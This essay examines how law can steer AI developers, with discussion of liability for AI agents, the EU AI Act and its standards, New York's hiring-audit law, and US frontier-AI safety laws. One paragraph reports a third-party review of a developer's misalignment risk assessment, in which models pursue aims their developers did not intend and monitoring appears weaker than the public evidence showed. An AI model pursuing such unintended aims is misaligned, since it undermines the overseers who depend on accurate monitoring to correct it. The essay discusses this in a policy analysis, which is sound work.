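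Teubner does not seem to have replied directly, but his work with Beckers contains part of an answer. Their rule makes the user pay, and users do respond to incentives. A broker liable for K1's mistakes has reason to test it, limit its trades or go back to human advisers. Better programming, which Auer suggests, would also do little to prevent errors that programmers cannot foresee.

Her first objection is harder to answer. A legislature could make the user liable whenever software does something that would be a breach if a human helper did it. Li would then have the same claim without K1 becoming a legal person of any kind. Teubner needs limited personhood mainly because German law, as he reads it, allows only persons to be helpers. That is a good reason for a judge, who has to work with the existing code, but a weak one for a legislature, which can change it.

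### How does EU law compare?

The EU has chosen to extend product liability. Its revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law, and it covers products that reach the market after that date. A manufacturer is liable for a defect without proof of fault. When the technology makes a defect or its effects too hard to prove, a court can presume them if the claimant shows that they are likely.

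This is close to what Beckers and Teubner advise against, because they think product liability treats software as a faulty object and misses its capacity to decide. The directive would do little for the victims in their three cases. It covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of private data, but not purely financial loss or damage to reputation. Manufacturers can also escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, although member states may restrict this defence. But the user who suffered liver damage in the invented chatbot case could probably sue the developer under the directive, whereas principal-agent liability would apply to the developer only if it was also the operator.

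The European Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. The directive would have helped claimants who had to prove fault by letting courts presume, in some cases, that a defendant's breach of duty caused the harmful output. But claimants would still have needed a defendant at fault, so the directive would not have closed the gap that worries Beckers and Teubner. National law still governs most claims outside product liability, so a court in one member state may compensate an investor like Li while a court in another refuses.

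### Can a digital company acquire a constitution?

Liability deals with particular wrongs after they happen, but Beckers and Teubner also see it as part of an emerging "digital constitution". *A teoria crítica dos sistemas de Gunther Teubner* (Elmauer and Kroschinsky, 2025) divides Teubner's career into three phases. He worked first on reflexive law, then on legal pluralism, the study of legal orders beyond the state, and most recently on societal constitutionalism, which holds that spheres other than politics can acquire constitutional limits of their own. The idea of a digital constitution comes from this last phase.

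State constitutions both create political power and restrain it. Teubner extends this idea to other spheres, because money, scientific knowledge and information can also expand at other people's expense. Golia (2023), in *Critique of digital constitutionalism*, gives the example of drug research, which is organised in a way that lets companies manipulate data, harming patients and science. Nobody has to intend the harm, so a rule against deliberate abuse may miss it.

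There is no world government to impose such limits on a global industry. According to this theory, they develop only when outside pressure is strong enough and the industry's own structures are open to it. Pressure can come from legislation, court judgments, political campaigns and public criticism. For instance, an AI company facing fines, staff protests and a loss of customers might set up a safety board with the power to stop a product. The board would be a real limit only if managers had to obey it even when a launch would be profitable.

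Golia's main example from the digital economy is *Lloyd v Google*. Richard Lloyd, a former head of a consumer group, sued Google on behalf of more than four million people, alleging that it had used their data commercially in 2011 and 2012 without their knowledge or consent. The UK Supreme Court ruled unanimously for Google in 2021. It held that each person would have had to show that Google used their own data unlawfully and that this caused them damage or distress, and that loss of control over the data was not enough.

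In Golia's view, the judgment follows from ordinary liberal assumptions, and activists who share them have few arguments against it. Under those assumptions, rights belong to separate individuals and depend heavily on courts for protection. This approach suits cases where a company seriously harms one person, but not cases where it slightly harms millions. A societal constitutionalist would instead examine how the company collects and profits from data, and who inside and outside it has the power to object.

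Both proposals give the state a role in regulating AI companies. Golia denies that societal constitutionalism means "less government" or self-regulation by industry, and he gives states a central role in creating the pressure and designing the internal rules. Beckers and Teubner would even let a regulator shut down dangerous systems.

The claim that a company will limit itself under enough pressure is weak because it doesn't specify how much is enough. The theory's defenders can always say that a company that limited itself was under enough pressure and that one that didn't needed more. The regulatory trilemma had a similar problem. To test the claim, researchers would have to measure the pressure on several companies first, through fines, lost sales or resignations, and then see which of them gave up profitable products.

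## Does the theory show that law can steer AI developers only indirectly?

Recent writers who apply systems theory to AI stop short of claiming that law can steer AI developers only indirectly, so testing the claim first requires piecing the argument together from work on related questions. The legal scholar Ricardo Campos comes closest in a chapter of *Digital Constitutionalism* (Spiecker gen. Döhmann, Schertel Mendes and Campos, 2025). He argues that private companies increasingly hold the knowledge about AI, and that states need procedures for generating the knowledge they use to apply their laws. He cites a newspaper report that Chinese officials showed little grasp of the technical details when they first met companies to discuss regulating algorithms.

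His remedy is "regulated self-regulation", in which the state sets the goals and supervises while companies supply the detailed standards. Under EU data protection law, for instance, accredited private bodies certify that a company handles personal data properly, and public authorities monitor those bodies. A Brazilian draft law on AI would combine self-regulatory bodies with an authority that can issue binding standards, order audits and impose penalties.

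This is close to Teubner's reflexive law, but Campos calls it "promising" and does not claim that it is the only approach that can work. He cites Luhmann but does not use the trilemma. He also gives reasons to doubt the approach. Small firms may find assessments too expensive, and firms in a competitive market may see compliance as a disadvantage. Brazilian companies have made little use of a similar option in data protection law, partly because they were unsure how it would work.

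A second strand of work concerns finance. In *Engineered Autopoiesis*, Markou (2026) reports Paterson's view that conventional regulation assumes policy translates directly into conduct, and that it is therefore poorly suited to smart contracts (programs that carry out transactions automatically).

Applied roughly to AI developers, the argument would start from how they turn research into models, models into revenue and revenue into more research. A statute would enter this cycle only as a cost, a legal risk or an engineering requirement, and the developer's own structure would determine which. Legislators also work with a picture of AI that soon goes out of date. *The EU AI Act* (Kutscher, 2025) recounts how the EU had to rework its draft act when generative models suddenly improved. On this view, detailed commands will therefore tend to be ignored, damage AI development or let developers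 take over the law, so legislators should instead shape how developers regulate themselves.

### A hiring law that employers could ignore

New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, covers software that substantially helps employers decide whom to hire or promote. Every year, an independent auditor must check whether the software favours applicants of one sex or race. The employer must publish the results and tell applicants that it uses the software.

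*Null Compliance* (2024) reports on 155 students who acted as job seekers and checked 391 employers five months after the law took effect. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. A missing report does not prove a violation, because the employer may not use such software or may have decided that the law doesn't apply. The law covers software only if its score is the sole factor in the decision, outweighs every other factor or overrules other conclusions. Two employers can therefore use the same model and have different duties, depending on how each describes its hiring process.

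The New York State Comptroller's office later examined enforcement between July 2023 and June 2025, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The city agency had found one problem among 32 companies. AI Audits USA's *Local Law 144 statistics* reports that the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential violations in the same group. The audit called enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The agency had particular trouble when employers disclosed nothing, according to a statement from the Comptroller reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025). The agency has agreed to adopt most of the audit's recommendations.

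This fits mutual indifference less well than it first seems to. The agency relied on complaints, and the law gave it no power to look for violations. Employers also had a good reason to keep quiet, because, as *Null Compliance* points out, a published audit that revealed bias could expose them to discrimination claims far larger than the city's fines. An employer that stays silent for this reason has understood the law well. Auditors found 17 potential violations where the agency found one, so a more determined agency would probably have got a different result.

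Local Law 144 is also a poor example of direct regulation. It requires an audit and publication rather than prohibiting biased software. The idea is that applicants will avoid unfair employers and employers will choose fairer tools. This is much closer to reflexive law than to a command about results, so the law's failure counts at least as much against Teubner's alternative as against the approach he criticized.

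### Did the AI Act damage AI development?

The EU's AI Act is a better test of direct regulation. It requires providers of "high-risk" systems, such as software that selects job applicants or assesses students, to manage risks, use suitable training data and make human oversight possible. Most of these requirements were due to apply from August 2026. After companies complained about the burden, the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone them, until December 2027 at the latest for systems used in areas such as hiring and education.

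The complaints had some basis. *The Bathtub of European AI Governance* (Deckenbrunnen, Buscemi and colleagues, 2026) cites several surveys and studies in which uncertainty about the Act made companies hesitate to invest. The technical standards meant to explain the duties still lacked approval in January 2026, only seven months before the original deadline.

But this evidence shows only uncertainty, while Teubner's second kind of failure requires a field that can no longer reproduce itself. The high-risk duties had not yet taken effect when companies complained, so the cost of complying with them cannot have caused the damage. Companies that want relief also have a reason to exaggerate. Deckenbrunnen and colleagues trace part of the hesitation to how the Act interacts with other laws. For example, a company that tests a medical product under a regulator's supervision may fear penalties under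 the separate rules on medical devices.

Expensive or unclear rules may still slow an industry down, but economists can explain that without a theory of closed systems, and the remedy may be clearer rules. The request for a delay also supports Scharpf's objection that organised interests obstruct steering more than closure does, because the companies understood what the Act would require and lobbied to change it.

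### Who writes the AI Act's standards?

The AI Act states many of its requirements in general terms and leaves the details to technical standards. Private European standards organisations draft these standards, and industry experts do much of the work. Kutscher traces this method to 1985, when the EU decided to limit some of its product legislation to basic requirements. Critics object that the method hands lawmaking to private bodies without democratic legitimacy.

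This could become a case of Teubner's third failure, in which the regulated field captures law. Suppose a committee writing a standard for hiring software has to decide how far the selection rates of men and women may differ. Engineers may treat this question about equality as one about measurement. Sociologists in Luhmann's tradition have made a related criticism of the Act, which treats harm to fundamental rights as a risk that providers and regulators can assess. They argue that judging how serious such a harm is requires ranking some rights and values above others, which is a political decision. Standards bodies have little experience with fundamental rights and may make that decision without anyone noticing.

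European institutions keep some control. The Commission decides whether to give a standard legal effect, and can write its own specifications if the standards bodies fail to produce adequate ones. In 2016 the EU's Court of Justice held that standards of this kind form part of EU law, so it can interpret them. Capture is therefore a risk here, but no one has observed it yet.

Danish employment law comes closer to what Teubner feared. Nielsen (2024), in *Introduction*, describes a provision that lets officials send unemployed people on an unlimited number of internships to clarify and develop their abilities. One woman, who had received benefits for almost ten years, said she was tired of thinking it would soon be over. The provision sets a goal but no condition for when the internships must stop. In Nielsen's view, other spheres have taken over giving the law its meaning.

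The AI Act's standards raise a further problem for Teubner. EU legislators delegated the details partly because they lacked the technical knowledge, and his theory recommends such delegation. If industry ends up controlling the standards, an indirect method will have produced one of the failures it was meant to prevent.

### Are the new American state laws reflexive?

Three American states have passed laws that look much like reflexive law. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of advanced AI to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days. It also protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from January 2027 on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They will have 72 hours to report an incident, and a first violation can carry a penalty of up to $1 million, according to The Paypers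 (November 2026), in *New York RAISE Act*. Illinois's SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, beginning in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster (July 2026), in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

None of these duties specifies how safe a developer's models have to be. The developer chooses its own precautions and then has to explain them in public. But the laws also contain ordinary commands, since a company must publish the document and report the incident or face a penalty. If commands could not reliably change what companies do, these would fail too, and reflexive law would have no way to influence developers.

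AI law compares less favourably with collective bargaining, Teubner's main example. Labour law gave employers an opponent with its own interests and the power to strike. Someone who reads a safety framework and finds it weak has no comparable power. Whistleblowers and auditors may partly make up for this, but New York City's experience gives reason for caution. Employers there hire the auditors, and nearly all the published audits put the disadvantaged group's selection rate above four-fifths of the most favoured group's, a common threshold in discrimination cases. *Null Compliance* suggests this may be because employers with worse results could use their discretion to avoid publishing them.

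There are limits to what even a capable and critical reviewer can establish. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, assessed its own systems and reported that, as of July 2026, there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning models pursuing aims their developers did not intend. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, examined this claim in *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026). Its best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and less because of the company's safeguards or training. METR called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

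A reviewer with access to unpublished material can correct a company's reasoning and warn the public that the evidence is thin. However, METR could not show that the models were safe, and it was not confident that the available methods would detect a higher risk. This is a problem for Teubner's advice to treat a regulated field as a black box and learn from its responses. Legislators can learn how unions respond to a new strike rule because strikes happen fairly often, but an AI catastrophe might happen only once, with no earlier cases to learn from. In that case regulators need to know what is happening inside the developer, and a published framework helps only if it gives them that knowledge.

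### If a ban works, is it still indirect?

The AI Act also contains outright prohibitions, which have applied since February 2025. For example, companies may not sell software for inferring employees' emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. Fines for breaking the prohibitions can reach 7 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover. Legislators don't need a detailed model of the AI industry to write such a rule, and a supplier can comply by removing the feature. Companies may still disobey the ban, but it doesn't depend on suppliers designing their own safeguards.

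In one copyright case, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle claims over pirated books, and the settlement received final approval in July 2026, as The Rio Times (November 2026) reports in *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training*. The case did not decide whether companies may train models on copyrighted books. Two California judges had ruled for AI companies on that question in June 2025, though one of them said that such copying would often be illegal. But other developers now know from the settlement that pirating books can be very expensive.

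A defender of Teubner would say that both examples are still indirect steering, because a company treats a fine or settlement as a cost and decides for itself how to respond. Nielsen repeats the example of an airline that obeys safety rules because it could otherwise lose its licence and a lot of money.

This is a reasonable description of how companies respond to law, but it fits every possible result. Whether a developer obeys a ban or ignores it, the result comes from the developer's own calculations. Both results count as indirect steering under this thesis, so it cannot be used to distinguish a strong law from a weak one.

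"Indirect" can describe either how a law takes effect or what it requires. All regulation of companies takes effect indirectly, because companies act on their own decisions. But laws differ in what they require. A ban on emotion recognition prescribes a result, while a duty to publish a safety framework doesn't. Closure supports only the claim about how laws take effect. Teubner's advice to legislators is about what laws should require, and it does not follow from closure, because a company has to translate both a ban and a duty to publish into its own terms.

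Differences in enforcement and in what each company stood to lose explain the cases better. *Null Compliance* calculates that an employer breaking Local Law 144 risked at most $547,500 a year, and the city seldom checked. The airline could lose its whole business. Closure cannot explain this difference, just as it could not explain the differences in Scharpf's comparison of national economies.

The theory is still useful for anticipating how companies will try to escape a rule. For instance, an employer may reduce the official weight of a hiring score so that Local Law 144 no longer applies, while its managers keep following the score. Legislators who expect companies to look for the cheapest response by their own criteria can write better direct rules as well as indirect ones.

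### Could AI take over the work of law?

AI may also change law from within. Markou examines this possibility in a critique of *The Legal Singularity* (2023), in which Abdi Aidid and Benjamin Alarie envisage computers that give an immediate and just answer to almost any legal question. As evidence that this is feasible, they offer models that predict with more than 90 per cent accuracy how courts will apply a doctrine of American tax law. Markou argues that such a system would replace law instead of perfecting it. In what he calls "engineered autopoiesis", people would still speak of rules, facts and reasons, but prediction and automatic control would take the place of legal argument.

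This might happen in welfare offices, for example. When a program helps decide who receives a benefit, discretion passes from officials to the program's designers, who choose which data count and what score leads to a refusal. A claimant can appeal, but a court will find it hard to examine those design choices. Predictions can also keep disputes out of court. If a lawyer's software gives a case a 5 per cent chance of success, the claimant may drop it, and no judge will hear the argument that might have changed the rule. When software detects a breach and imposes the penalty at once, the person penalised has no time to object beforehand.

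Markou thinks law needs this time because it learns differently from a prediction system. Courts don't revise the rule against stealing when someone steals, whereas a prediction system adjusts when its predictions turn out wrong. A court can also overturn a precedent with one judgment, while new data only add to what a machine-learning model has already learned.

Markou's main example from the courts is *State v Loomis*, in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to use COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely an offender is to commit further crimes. The score does not bind judges, but they may feel obliged to explain why they depart from it, and if they follow it they can defend the sentence with statistics as well as law. Markou accepts that courts still have to give reasons and hear appeals, and that these duties made the challenge to COMPAS possible. His argument is therefore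 mostly a warning about a project that nobody has fully carried out.

Markou's claim that the result would be "no longer law" is harder to defend. He grants that the system could still sort conduct into legal and illegal, and for Luhmann any communication that uses this code belongs to law. Markou's better argument is that software designers would set many of the rules for applying the code, which in Luhmann's theory come from earlier legal decisions. A judge who takes account of a risk score still writes a judgment that cites law, so legal decisions still build on earlier ones. This is much less clear when a program refuses a benefit and no official ever decides the case.
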